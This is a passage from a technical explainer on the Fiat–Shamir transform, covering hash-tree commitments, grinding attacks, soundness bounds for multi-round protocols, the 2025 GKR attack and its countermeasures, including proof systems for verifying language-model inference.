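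The prover must not know the positions when it writes the table, or it could make only those fifty entries right. Publishing the whole table would make the proof very large, so the prover commits to it with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, this takes three levels of pairing.

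To open one entry later, the prover reveals the entry and the sibling hash at each level of the tree, and the checker recomputes the path to the root. If the hash function is collision-resistant, the prover cannot open the same position in two ways. For a table of about a million entries, each opening needs twenty hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for fifty openings take up about 32 kilobytes.

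Ben-Sasson and colleagues combine hash trees with the Fiat–Shamir transform as follows.

1. The prover hashes the statement to get a starting value.
2. It hashes the statement with the current value to get the challenge for the round.
3. It writes its table in answer to the challenge, builds the tree, and hashes the root with the current value to get the next value.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every round. It then hashes the statement with the last value, and the result determines which positions to open.
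5. It publishes the roots, the last value, the entries at the chosen positions and the hashes needed to check them.

The running value depends on every root so far, in order, so it serves as the growing transcript. A checker recomputes all the values, challenges and positions, checks each opened entry against its root, and then accepts or rejects as the original verifier would. Micali had earlier used this idea for a proof with a single table, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of both his construction and Fiat and Shamir's.

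### Why the verifier must have no secrets

The transform works only for public-coin protocols. A protocol for proving that two graphs are *not* isomorphic illustrates why. *Lecture 6* (Rubinfeld and de Castro, 2017) describes a version that resembles the earlier coin-tossing protocol about squares. The verifier secretly tosses a coin, scrambles the first graph on heads or the second on tails, and asks the prover which one it scrambled. A prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly if the graphs are not isomorphic, but can only guess if they are.

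Suppose a hash function replaces this verifier, and its output determines both the coin toss and the scrambling. The prover can compute the hash too, so it knows how the coin landed. It can then answer correctly every time, even when the two graphs are isomorphic, so the published proof of a false claim passes every check.

Hiding the coin from everyone does not help either. A hash function might be made to output a graph directly, without a coin, but then the checker could not tell whether the prover's answer was right. The protocol needs someone who knows the coin and keeps it from the prover, and a public function cannot replace that person because the prover can compute it too.

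Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion from private to public coins gets around this by having the prover convince the verifier that a particular set is large. Rubinfeld and de Castro begin describing the version for graphs, where the set contains every graph that can be made by relabelling the points of either graph. If the two graphs have n points and no symmetries, the set has n! members when the graphs are isomorphic and 2 × n! when they are not. For six points, that is 720 or 1,440. The prover can therefore show that the graphs are not isomorphic by showing that the set has the larger size.

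The verifier picks and announces a random function that assigns each possible graph a short string of bits. The prover must find a graph in the set whose string is all zeros, and show how to relabel one of the original graphs to get it. If the strings are twelve bits long, there are 4,096 possible strings. If the set has 720 graphs, the chance that at least one gets the all-zero string is at most 18 in 100. If it has 1,440, the chance is at least 28 in 100. It takes many attempts to tell from the success rate which size the set is.

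Here the verifier doesn't need to keep anything secret. Knowing the function doesn't let the prover add members to the set, so a hash can choose the function, as long as the proof covers enough attempts at once. Ben-Sasson and colleagues recount that, in general, the conversion adds at most two messages. But it can require a lot of computation from the prover. In the graph example, the prover may have to search the whole set, which has more than 10^18 members for twenty points.

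### What a checker needs besides the proof

The proof (18, 3) is meaningless without the statement it proves. Orrù and Yun leave the statement out of the proof string and expect the checker to have it already.

The checker needs the exact statement and must know what it is about. The proof shows that somebody knew x for y = 13, but not that 13 is the company's key. The electronic elections that Keeler and Smyth describe have the same limit. Anyone can check the announced result using the public key, the collected ballots and the proof of the count. But if the system had dropped some ballots before the count, the proof would still be correct for an incomplete set of ballots. Keeler and Smyth therefore also require that each voter can check that their own ballot is in the collection.

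The public parameters must come from a source that the checker trusts. If the prover chose the modulus, it could be as small as 23, and anyone could look up the secret in a table. In Fiat and Shamir's scheme, a trusted centre such as a government publishes the modulus and issues the cards after checking people's identities. Anyone who knows the prime factors of that modulus can compute square roots and make a card in any name, so every checker relies on the centre to keep the factors secret and not to forge cards. Even with trusted parameters, the checker must test that the numbers in the statement are of the right kind, for example that y is a power of g. Orrù and Yun assign this test to the checker because the transform doesn't do it.

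The checking software must also use the agreed hash function, feed it the agreed inputs in the agreed order (leaving one out can let false proofs pass), and apply the right test. Orrù and Yun recommend that checking involve no randomness, so two correct programs given the same inputs should always agree. A regulator and a foreign government can each write or commission their own program and compare results. Their draft also supplies sample proofs for testing such programs, including invalid ones that the programs should reject.

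A proof that passes the check doesn't show who sent it or when the prover wrote it. A live run shows that the card in front of the terminal can answer now. Anyone can copy a written proof, so if Alice logged in by sending Bob a proof that she knows her password, Bob could send the same proof to another website. Orrù and Yun require the hash to include an identifier for the application, so a proof written for one website fails at another. An application that also needs to reject old proofs can add a date or a period number to the identifier.

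## What the prover gains from unlimited retries

In a live run of the small Schnorr protocol, the verifier catches a prover who does not know x ten times out of eleven, and can refuse to deal with that prover again. When a hash function supplies the challenge, nobody sees the failed attempts. The prover can use a technique called grinding, in which it forms a commitment, hashes it to get the challenge, and tries another commitment if it cannot answer. It then publishes only the attempt that worked.

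The forger who writes transcripts backwards can produce a valid proof in the toy example by retrying. Picking the challenge 5 and the response 9 led to the commitment 13, whose hash is 2, not 5, so that attempt failed. Suppose the forger later picks the challenge 10 and the response 8. The commitment is then 2^8 divided by 13^10, which is 16 modulo 23, and the hash of the statement with 16 is 10. This matches the chosen challenge, so the forger publishes (16, 8). The proof passes, and an honest prover who picked r = 4 would have published the same one.

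Each attempt works with probability 1/11, so the forger needs about eleven hash calls on average. After thirty attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 94%.

### The bound for one challenge

Let e be the soundness error of a three-message protocol, and let Q be the number of hash calls the prover can make. If the statement is false, then for any commitment the prover can answer at most a fraction e of the possible challenges. A random oracle gives each new commitment an independent challenge, so each call succeeds with probability at most e. Summing over all the calls, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most Q·e.

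Hashing the same commitment twice gives the same challenge, but the prover can get a new one by changing just one random number in the commitment. Strictly, the bound is (Q + 1)·e, because the prover can also publish a proof without hashing its commitment first and hope that the checker's hash call returns a favorable challenge.

When Q·e is small, it is close to the true probability. It overstates the risk when Q is near 1/e, and it guarantees nothing once Q·e reaches 1. A protocol with an error of one in a billion is safe enough for most live uses, but after the transform, a machine that computes a billion hashes a second could find a false proof in about a second, if each attempt takes one hash.

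### Forty checks or 104

Suppose that a company claims to have carried out a long computation, but half of the steps are wrong. It commits to all the steps. Each spot check then picks a step at random, and the verifier tests whether that step is correct. One check misses the errors with probability 1/2, and k checks all miss them with probability 1/2^k. (The checks may pick the same step twice, so each has the same chance.)

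If the verifier wants an error of at most 2^−40, which is about one in a trillion, 40 checks are enough in a live run. For a hashed proof, the designer must also decide how many attempts to guard against. A common choice is 2^64, which would take a thousand machines, each making a billion attempts a second, about seven months. The requirement is then

2^64 · 2^−k ≤ 2^−40,

which gives k = 104. The table shows what different numbers of checks achieve.

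| Checks | Live error | Bound after 2^40 attempts | Bound after 2^64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^−20 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 40 | 2^−40 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 64 | 2^−64 | 2^−24 | no guarantee |
| 104 | 2^−104 | 2^−64 | 2^−40 |
| 128 | 2^−128 | 2^−88 | 2^−64 |

Protection against grinding requires 64 extra checks in this example, and each further doubling of the prover's attempts requires one more. If only a tenth of the steps are wrong, each check is more likely to miss them, so a live run needs 264 checks and a hashed one needs 685. In general, if a fraction s of the steps is wrong and the target error is ε, the number of checks must be at least ln(Q/ε) divided by −ln(1 − s), where Q is the number of attempts the prover can make and equals 1 in a live run.

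An attempt usually takes more computation than one hash, because the prover has to alter its commitment each time. Lim and Yong (2026) measured the computation per attempt in *Seal, Then Sample*, for a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation. The system divides the computation into chunks, commits to the values that pass between them, and then selects the chunks to prove. For GPT-2, a small language model, it selects from 25 chunks. The attacker fabricates the values at one boundary, which makes the chunks on both sides wrong, and keeps changing those values until the sample misses both chunks.

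Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, since the attacker only had to recommit to one boundary, not rerun the model. Over 200 trials per setting, the average number of attempts matched the theory. By the formula that Lim and Yong use, even a sample of 20 of the 25 chunks would miss both wrong ones with probability 1/30. A live verifier would usually catch this cheat, but a grinding prover would need only about thirty attempts, which would take less than half a second.

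Lim and Yong's largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, sampled only 3 of 161 chunks. A single wrong chunk escapes that sample 98% of the time, so a cheating prover rarely needs to retry. Repeating a live audit can make up for such sparse sampling. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits of the same corruption have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 audits have a 95% chance. Repetition doesn't give this protection when the challenges come from a hash, because the prover can retry each proof until it passes.

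### Taking the challenge from outside

A prover cannot grind if somebody else supplies the challenge after the commitment is fixed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) compares two modes and shows that this also reduces the number of checks. The preprint, by a single independent researcher, proposes proofs that a company's language model response came from the model it advertised. Both modes check random samples of the computation.

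The public mode uses 315 samples and takes its challenges from a hash, so anyone can check the proof without taking part. The other mode uses a random seed from a client or auditor and needs only 153 samples.

Each mode divides its samples equally among three pools:

- computation on the input, such as the user's prompt,
- computation that produces the response, and
- generation steps, where the check is whether the provider chose the next token (a word or piece of a word) by the agreed rule.

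Separate pools stop a long prompt from hiding a response generated by a model that uses less compute. In Song's example, the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the response has 500, so generating the response takes only about 5% of the computation. A provider could use such a model for the entire response and still have 95% of a single combined pool correct. With separate pools, the entire response pool would be wrong.

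The public mode takes 105 samples from each pool, one more than the 104 in the example above, because Song reserves half of the permitted error for other ways the proof could fail. As in that example, the guarantee applies when at least half of a pool is wrong. A provider that keeps the wrong share just below half can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the total from 315 samples to 2,073.

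The outside seed does not by itself account for the drop from 315 to 153, because the two modes have different targets. The public mode allows an error of 2^−40 against 2^64 attempts. The seeded mode allows an error of 2^−20, about one in a million, against 2^30 attempts, about a billion. Song's figures for the other combinations make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Attempts allowed for | Total samples for error 2^−20 | Total samples for error 2^−40 |
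|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | 153 | 213 |
| 2^64 | 255 | 315 |

Lowering the limit on attempts saves 102 of the 162 samples, and accepting a larger error saves the other 60. Only the first saving is related to the seed. Song counts attempts over the whole life of the service, so the limit has to cover all the service's responses.

Song verified the sample counts in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and they are also easy to check by hand. The full security theorem is less certain because it depends on cryptographic assumptions and on steps that the Lean proofs do not cover.

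An outside seed prevents grinding only if the prover is bound to one commitment. In Song's seeded mode, the provider sends a hash of its committed data when the response ends, and the client or auditor must record this hash before releasing the seed. Lim and Yong point out two ways a prover could still retry. It could register many commitments in advance and pick a favorable one after seeing the challenge. It could also choose among past values if the challenge comes from a public randomness beacon, which publishes random values at stated times. The auditor therefore has to accept only one commitment per request and specify in advance which beacon value will be used. A prover that gets an unfavorable challenge can still refuse to answer, so the parties also need a rule for refusals.

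A third party who reads a seeded proof has the same doubts about the challenge as one who reads a live transcript. The hashed proof avoids these doubts but requires more samples.

### Extracting the secret from a forger

The Q·e bound assumed that the statement being proved was false, but in Schnorr's protocol the question is whether the prover knows x. A proof that a forger cannot do much better than grinding must therefore show that a successful forger could be used to compute x.

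David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave the standard argument, called the forking lemma, in 1996. It uses the random oracle model, where the person running the forger also answers its hash calls.

1. Run the forger, giving random answers to its hash calls, until it produces a proof. The challenge in that proof was the answer to one of the calls, say the 500th.
2. Run the forger again with the same internal coin tosses and the same first 499 answers. It behaves identically up to that point, so its 500th call contains the same commitment.
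3. Give new random answers from the 500th call onwards. If the forger again produces a proof that uses the 500th call, there are now two responses to one commitment.

As in the live protocol, these two responses reveal x. An efficient forger would therefore give an efficient way to compute discrete logarithms, and no such method is known.

The second run may finish a different proof, which makes x harder to extract. Attema, Fehr and Klooß illustrate this in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* with a prover that prepares Q commitments, hashes them all, and uses the answers to choose which proof to complete. When the answers change, the prover completes the same proof again with probability only 1/Q, so extracting x takes about Q times as much work as producing a proof.

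For a forger that succeeds with probability p, the forking lemma extracts x with probability roughly p²/Q, which is enough to rule out efficient forgers in principle. At a fixed key size, however, the guarantee is weaker than the difficulty of discrete logarithms would suggest. It excludes only forgers that, even with the extra work of extraction, would compute discrete logarithms faster than the best known method. This gap does not imply an attack, but a designer who wants the theorem to cover a particular key size has to allow for it.

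### Protocols with many challenges

Repeating the toy Schnorr protocol ten times reduces a cheating prover's chance of success in the interactive version to about one in 26 billion. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, how much protection the repetition gives depends on how the runs are arranged.

If a cheating prover puts all ten commitments in one message and gets all ten challenges from one hash call, it has to guess all ten correctly at once, which takes about 26 billion attempts. But if the runs follow one another, each with its own hash call, the prover can retry the first run until it works, which takes about eleven attempts, then keep it and do the same with the second. The whole forgery takes about 110 hash calls. Including all the earlier messages in each hash does not prevent this, because the prover never has to change a finished run.

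The same attack works at realistic sizes. Four successive rounds, each with an error of 2^−32, have a combined error of 2^−128 when run live, which looks very safe. A grinding prover needs about 2^32 attempts per round, or 2^34 in total. At a billion attempts a second, this takes 17 seconds.

According to Attema, Fehr and Klooß, if a protocol has μ challenges and error e when run interactively, its error after the transform can be as large as about Q^μ·e, where Q is the number of hash queries the prover makes. The loss therefore grows exponentially with the number of challenges. Running a Schnorr-type protocol several times in succession comes close to this limit.

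Attema, Fehr and Klooß prove in their main theorem that many protocols do much better. Schnorr's protocol is called special-sound because valid answers to two challenges for the same commitment reveal the secret. In a longer special-sound protocol, anyone can compute the witness from a complete tree of transcripts that splits at every challenge into a fixed number of branches. For these protocols, they prove that the transform raises the error from e to at most (Q + 1)·e, however many rounds there are.

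To prove this, they had to build the tree without repeating the factor of Q at every level. Most reruns of the prover finish the wrong proof, so completing every branch would take about Q^μ runs. Their procedure checks the first transcript of each new branch and immediately abandons the branch if that transcript belongs to another proof, so the expected number of runs grows only in proportion to Q. *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, ..., Γµ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a wider class of protocols, including those that commit to long messages with hash trees.

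In this theorem, e is the error computed from the shape of the tree. For ten successive Schnorr runs, two different answers in any one run reveal x, so e is about 1/11 rather than one in 26 billion. The theorem therefore does not contradict the attack.

Running many copies of a protocol in parallel is also not always safe. Suppose a protocol has two challenges and a cheat succeeds if either is lucky, each with probability 2^−10. One copy has an error of about 2^−9, so twelve copies in parallel have a live error of about 2^−108. A grinding prover can divide the copies into two groups of six. It retries the first message until the first challenge is lucky for every copy in one group, which takes about 2^60 attempts, then retries the second message until the second challenge is lucky for every copy in the other. This takes about 2^61 attempts in total, far fewer than the 2^108 one would expect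 from the live error. Attema, Fehr and Klooß prove that an attack with this kind of security loss works on parallel repetitions of typical special-sound protocols with several challenges, including some published lattice-based protocols.

### Measuring security round by round

State-restoration soundness, introduced by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, is one of two stronger definitions of soundness that help designers avoid these traps. It lets the prover return a live verifier to any earlier point and get a new challenge, up to Q times. A grinding prover can do the same by itself, so a protocol that stays sound under these conditions is also sound after the transform in the random oracle model.

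Round-by-round soundness is often easier to calculate with. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026), a paper on checking computations over encrypted data, explains it by assigning each partial transcript a state, either "accept" or "reject". A false statement starts in the reject state, and a transcript that ends there fails the check. If each new challenge changes reject to accept with probability at most e, then a prover who makes Q hash calls reaches accept with probability at most Q·e, regardless of the number of rounds.

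The sum-check protocol does well by this measure. One lucky challenge in any round is enough to cheat, so the live error already adds up the chances from all the rounds. Ten successive Schnorr runs do badly because their live error is the product of the chances of cheating in each run, while a grinding prover can retry each run separately until it succeeds. Their round-by-round error cannot be smaller than 1/11.

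Song uses this method and warns against applying the single-challenge bound to a long protocol. A prover might use one hash call on a commitment with a hopeless sample and all its remaining calls on a later challenge, so every round needs its own margin. If the challenges came from a set of 2^128 numbers, one table lookup in Song's design would have an error of about 2^−96. After 2^64 attempts, a cheating prover's chance of success would be about 2^−32, which is above the target of 2^−40. Song therefore draws the challenges from a set of about 2^192 numbers.

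If no better bound is available, the designer may have to limit the number of rounds. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) constructs certificates that let users check a learning algorithm's result against their own data. Some algorithms draw new random numbers in several stages, and the error bound after the transform grows exponentially with the number of stages. The paper's theorem for these algorithms therefore covers only a fixed number of stages.

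### Choosing the parameters

A designer who wants to publish a hashed proof has to work backwards from the final error. To keep that error to 2^−40 against a prover who makes 2^64 attempts, the error at each challenge must be at most 2^−104, provided that a linear bound applies. If only the general bound is available, a protocol with five challenges could need an interactive error as small as 2^−360, because the bound multiplies that error by the fifth power of the number of attempts, which is 2^320.

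In the earlier sum-check example, with thirty variables and a prime close to 2^61, the interactive protocol had an error probability below one in 10^16. That is low enough when the verifier picks the challenges. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, each hash call has a chance of about 2^−61 of letting a false claim pass, so a prover who can make 2^64 attempts should expect to succeed. To be reliable as a public proof, the same protocol must draw its challenges from a much larger set.

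A regulator told that a proof has an error of one in a trillion should ask how many retries, if any, that figure allows for. If it is the error of an interactive proof with 40 spot checks, a prover who can retry privately needs about a trillion attempts to produce a false proof. Even a figure that includes retries relies on the hash function behaving like a random oracle.

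## Where real hash functions fall short of random challenges

The error bounds for hashed proofs assume a random oracle, but a real hash function is a short public program. Anyone can run SHA-256, study its code or copy it into a larger program. Copying matters most because many proof systems prove claims about programs, so a prover can choose a program that contains the same hash function that generates the proof's challenges.

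### Protocols designed to fail

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in 1998 that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. For example, a secure signature scheme can be given an extra rule for messages that are programs. The signer runs the program on the program's own text for a limited number of steps. If the output equals the hash of that text, the signer publishes its secret key.

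The rule is harmless with a random oracle. An attacker must finish writing the program before asking the oracle for the hash of its text, so the program's 256-bit output matches that hash with probability 2^−256 per attempt. With SHA-256, the attacker submits the code of SHA-256 as the message. This program outputs the hash of its own text when run on that text, so the signer reveals the key. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit that function's code instead.

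Barak's 2001 work showed that the problem also affects the Fiat–Shamir transform. His protocol lets a prover succeed by showing either that the statement is true or that its commitment contains a program that outputs the verifier's next challenge. Barak included the second option for the simulator, which can commit to the verifier's code. A cheating prover in a live run cannot use it, because no program reliably predicts a random challenge. After the transform, the hash function computes the challenge, so the prover can commit to the hash function. In 2003, Goldwasser and Kalai described a three-message identification scheme that is secure when run live but gives forgeable signatures after the transform, whichever hash function the designer picks.

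Designers could dismiss these examples because nobody would put such an odd rule in a real protocol. In 2019, Bartusek and colleagues came closer to practice by attacking the usual combination of hash trees and hashed challenges, but at least one component still had to be artificial. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presented the first attack on a standard protocol, a proof system built on the GKR protocol, which is named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

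### The GKR protocol

The GKR protocol checks the output of a layered arithmetic circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies numbers from the layer below. The verifier starts from the claimed output and works down to the input, running the sum-check protocol once per layer.

A one-layer circuit shows how this works, again modulo 17. The inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. One gate multiplies the first two and another multiplies the last two, so the outputs are 2 and 12. The verifier treats these as the values of a line at X = 0 and X = 1, which gives 10X + 2. It then picks a random point, say X = 3, where the line equals 32, or 15 modulo 17. As before, a false line would match the true one on at most one of the seventeen points.

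The prover must now show that the true output line has the value 15 at 3. The left-hand inputs, 1 and 3, give the line L(X) = 2X + 1, and the right-hand inputs, 2 and 4, give R(X) = 2X + 2. The value of the output line at 3 is a weighted sum of the two products:

−2 · L(0)R(0) + 3 · L(1)R(1) = −4 + 36 = 32.

The weights −2 and 3 turn any line's values at 0 and 1 into its value at 3. The sum-check protocol can check this sum, and ends with a claim about L and R at one random point. If the point is 2, the prover claims that L(2) = 5 and R(2) = 6, which the verifier can verify from the inputs.

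In a deeper circuit, L and R describe the layer below, whose values the verifier doesn't have. The verifier uses one more random challenge to merge the two claims into one, then repeats the procedure until it reaches the inputs.

Practical systems usually add a witness, an extra input that the prover keeps to itself. At the start, the prover commits to a polynomial that encodes the witness, using a scheme that later lets it prove the polynomial's value at individual points. The verifier stores only a short digest of the circuit, such as its hash. The prover never commits to the values in the circuit's middle layers. Skipping those commitments saves a great deal of work, but Khovratovich and colleagues identify it as one of the features that made their attack possible.

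### A circuit that computes its own challenge

In the hashed version, the first challenge is the hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output, the commitment to the witness and any public input. Khovratovich and colleagues construct a circuit that takes no public input and does the following.

1. It treats its witness as the digest of some circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to that witness.
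3. It hashes the digest, the output (0, 0) and the commitment. Call the result γ.
4. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by 1, so no witness can make the circuit output (0, 0), but the cheating prover claims that one does.

The prover uses the digest of this circuit as its witness. Step 3 then computes the same hash that determines the proof's first challenge, so the challenge equals γ. Suppose γ is 6. The true outputs, 6 and 5, give the line 6 − X, while the claimed outputs, 0 and 0, give a line that is 0 everywhere. Both lines are 0 at the challenge, X = 6, so the claim that remains after the first round is true, and the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly. The proof passes every time, without grinding.

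A live verifier would pick 6 only one time in seventeen, and far more rarely with numbers of realistic size.

In the earlier sum-check example, the hash covered the line that a cheating prover had to fit to the challenge. Here the hash covers the claimed output but not the true output, so the circuit can compute a true output that fits the challenge. The digest isn't circular either, because the prover finishes the circuit before computing its digest and supplying it as the witness.

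Khovratovich and colleagues prove that such a circuit exists for every hash function and every commitment scheme of the required kind. The system only has to accept circuits a few layers deeper than those needed to compute the hash and the commitment. The attack works even though the hash includes the complete statement, as it should, so it doesn't depend on a coding mistake.

Security proofs in the random oracle model remain correct, but they don't cover this case. Arnon and Yogev explain that those proofs fix the protocol before introducing the oracle, so the circuit has no access to it. A real hash function is itself a small circuit, which a prover can build into a larger one.

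### Two circuits for the same function

A second attack in the same paper works even on claims about useful functions that have nothing to do with hashing. Given almost any circuit, an input and a desired output, Khovratovich and colleagues construct another circuit that computes exactly the same function, together with an accepted proof that it gives the desired output for that input. The original circuit only needs a witness at least as long as the digest.

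The new circuit ends with a selector, which takes four inputs and computes

(a − b)(c − d) + d.

Suppose the true output is 3 and the prover wants to claim 5. The circuit computes a number γ and sets a = γ, b = γ − 1, c = 3 and d = 5. Since a − b is always 1, the selector outputs 3. If a and b were both 0, it would output 5.

The cheating prover proves the last part of the circuit as though a and b were 0. This part of the proof ends with a claim about the value of the polynomial that encodes the selector's four inputs, at a point the hash determines. The polynomials for the true and false inputs agree at any point whose first coordinate is γ. The circuit computes γ by simulating this part of the proof, so the first coordinate does equal γ. The claim is therefore true for the real inputs, and the prover completes the rest of the proof honestly.

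Testing the new circuit on every possible input would reveal no error. Any guarantee for this proof system would therefore have to depend on the circuit's structure as well as the function it computes. Inspecting the circuit may not reveal the problem either, since programmers have tools to disguise what code does. The attack does not seem to work on very simple circuits with one standard form, such as a circuit that multiplies a long list of numbers.

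### Choosing the circuit before or after the hash

Both attacks break adaptive soundness, which should hold even if the prover chooses the statement after seeing the full specification of the hash function and the commitment scheme. Non-adaptive soundness is weaker because the prover must fix the statement before seeing that specification. A designer could try to enforce this order by fixing the circuit before adding a fresh random key to the hash function, so that nobody could have built the key into the circuit.

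Khovratovich and colleagues also describe attacks that work in this setting. The attacks use a general-purpose circuit that runs any program the prover supplies as part of the witness. The circuit is the same for every hash function, and the prover can include the hash function's code and key in the program.

One version of this attack works against any efficient hash function and commitment scheme. Its program is a quine, meaning that it can compute its own text, so it can also compute the commitment to itself. This version is impractical because it needs a very deep circuit. Another version takes less computation but needs a scheme in which the commitment to a program and its data is the sum of two separate commitments. Several common schemes have this property. Banning circuits that contain the hash function is therefore not enough, because a general-purpose circuit can run such a circuit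 supplied in the witness.

### How much the attack matters

The attack affected at least one working system. Khovratovich and colleagues told the company Polyhedra about it before publishing, and Polyhedra added countermeasures to its Expander software, which uses GKR.

Security experts disagree about the consequences of this result. Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. He says that researchers have published dozens of papers on odd cases in which the transform fails, and that the new one extends the problem to slightly less odd cases that are "still highly contrived". He also thinks that the result makes general proofs of security impossible. Examples by Barak and by Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out a proof covering every protocol, and the new result also rules out a proof covering every circuit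 in a protocol that people use.

Yogev was more worried in *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In a passage that Hasnain quotes on a reading blog, he says he believes the attack "could be easily used to actually steal money". In the same passage, Canetti suggests that cryptographers may need to revise other things they think they have proven.

The risk depends on who writes the circuit. A company that can submit its own circuit can insert a selector or a copy of the hash function, which it cannot do if a regulator publishes one simple circuit that every company must use. Blockchains that accept programs from strangers are at greater risk, because anyone who gains from a false proof can also write the program.

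Circuits that compute the hash function are not unusual. In a recursive proof, the prover shows that it ran the checking program on an earlier proof and that the earlier proof passed. Designers use this to compress many proofs into one. The checking program has to recompute the challenges, so its circuit must contain the hash function. Nobody could write this circuit for a random oracle, which has no short description, so the usual security proof doesn't cover recursive proofs. Matthew Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* stresses that the attack concerns a very common situation, in which designers start with an interactive protocol.

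Orrù and Yun recommend their version of the transform for recursive proofs because a circuit can recompute its challenges with little computation. This also makes attacks easier, because an attacker's circuit has to compute the challenges too. In their November 2026 draft, they state that nobody can prove a false statement "in the random oracle model", and they don't cite the 2025 attack.

This question also matters for proofs about AI models. *zkComposer* (2026) describes GKR with challenges from a hash such as SHA-3 as standard in systems that prove machine-learning computations, and justifies this practice by the random oracle model. *VRMaaS* (2026), which proves the scores that a model assigns to other models' answers, takes its sum-check challenges from Poseidon2, a hash function that circuits can compute efficiently. A checker can guard against a planted selector by building the circuit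 from the model's published design instead of accepting the company's circuit. This may not be enough if the model's weights are a hidden witness, because a large network with suitably chosen weights could in principle compute a hash function.

### Keeping the hash out of the circuit's reach

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest that a system accept only circuits too weak to compute the hash function. The designer could apply the hash function many times, so that computing the result takes more layers than any circuit may have. Alternatively, the prover could commit to some of the intermediate values, which allows shallower circuits. They know of no attack on systems with these countermeasures but leave open whether such systems are secure.

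Arnon and Yogev consider this approach impractical. The checker must also compute the hash, so a hash too hard for the circuit to compute would make checking the proof more work than running the circuit. They propose a version of the transform in which the challenge is hard to compute but easy to check.

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the circuit has gates.
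3. It hashes the statement, the message and the solution to get the challenge.
4. It publishes the solution with the proof, so that the checker only has to verify it.

The attacking circuit would now need the puzzle's solution to compute its own challenge, but it is too small to find it. The prover cannot put the solution in the witness either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to the witness.

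Bitcoin's puzzles, in which a miner searches for an input whose hash starts with enough zeros, would not be suitable because a single guess can succeed too easily. If a puzzle takes a million attempts on average, one guess works with probability one in a million, and a proof system needs much smaller error probabilities. Arnon and Yogev instead have the prover build a hash tree over a long list of entries derived from the puzzle. The hash of the root then determines which entries the prover must open. A prover who has built only half of the tree has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of being able to open 128 random entries.

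They prove this version secure even when circuits have access to the random oracle, where the ordinary transform fails. The proof covers three-message protocols, so it doesn't apply to GKR, which has many rounds and also needs a short description of the circuit. They regard the proof as evidence that the known attack on GKR would fail, but warn that an attack on the internal structure of a particular hash function could still work.

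### Hash functions with a security proof

Another approach is to drop the random oracle and prove that a specific hash function is good enough for a specific protocol. The function doesn't have to look random in every respect, as long as it stops a prover with a false statement from finding a first message that hashes to a challenge the prover can answer.

In the earlier false proof that 1 + 2 = 5, the line 8X + 7 could pass only if the challenge was 4, so 4 is that line's bad challenge. Anyone can compute a false line's bad challenge, if it has one, by finding where the line meets the true line. To cheat, the prover needs a false line whose hash equals its bad challenge. A hash function is correlation-intractable for a rule if nobody can efficiently find an input whose hash is the value the rule assigns to that input.

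Canetti and colleagues showed in 2019 how to build such functions for rules that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The function's public key contains an encrypted program, and one computes the hash by running this program on the input without decrypting it. In normal use the program does nothing of interest. To prove security, one imagines replacing it with a program for which the hash never equals the bad challenge. An attacker cannot tell the two encrypted programs apart, so if it could find a bad challenge with the ordinary program, it would succeed about as often with the replacement, where success is impossible.

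This construction needed the extra assumption that the encryption stays secure even when it is used to encrypt its own secret key. Peikert and Shiehian removed this assumption later in 2019. Their proof needs only the standard assumption that learning with errors is hard. In this lattice problem, one has to solve linear equations that each contain a small random error. Both constructions give non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for any claim with an efficiently checkable witness.

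In 2021, Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang extended the approach to GKR, using a stronger version of the same lattice assumption. Kalai told Communications of the ACM that they had proved the transform sound for GKR under standard assumptions. Their theorem applies to computations of limited depth without a hidden witness, so it doesn't cover the system that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. Hidden witnesses are difficult because, as Gentry and Wichs showed in 2011, the usual proof methods cannot establish, from standard assumptions, the security of very short proofs for all claims with a witness.

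Deployed systems mostly use ordinary hash functions and rely on the random-oracle assumption because, according to Arnon and Yogev, the provable alternatives are often inefficient in practice.

Computer-checked mathematics has not removed this assumption. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, analyses GKR for proofs that someone updated a hash tree correctly. For a circuit with a hundred layers that each read about a million values, Kim's formula gives an error of about 2^−110. A proof-checking program verified part of the argument, and the rest is written out in a manuscript that AI systems drafted under Kim's direction. The analysis covers only live challenges. Kim cites the 2025 attack and makes no security claim for the hashed version.

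Some of the projects that Kim surveys cover the hashed version. One of them, Longfellow, has a computer-checked bound for a model of its verifier, about 2^−52 against a prover who makes 2^64 hash calls. The bound counts calls to an oracle, so applying it to the real software requires assuming that the hash function behaves like one.

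## Implementation errors that let false proofs pass

The attack on GKR works even when the software hashes everything it should. Most of the documented failures in working software are simpler. The programmers left something out of the hash, usually part of the statement. *How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) calls this the weak Fiat–Shamir transform, which hashes only the commitment. The strong transform also hashes the statement.

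### Choosing the claim last

Suppose the challenge c in the small Schnorr example is the hash of the commitment a alone. The checker tests the same equation as before, but c no longer depends on the public key y, so a forger can choose y last.

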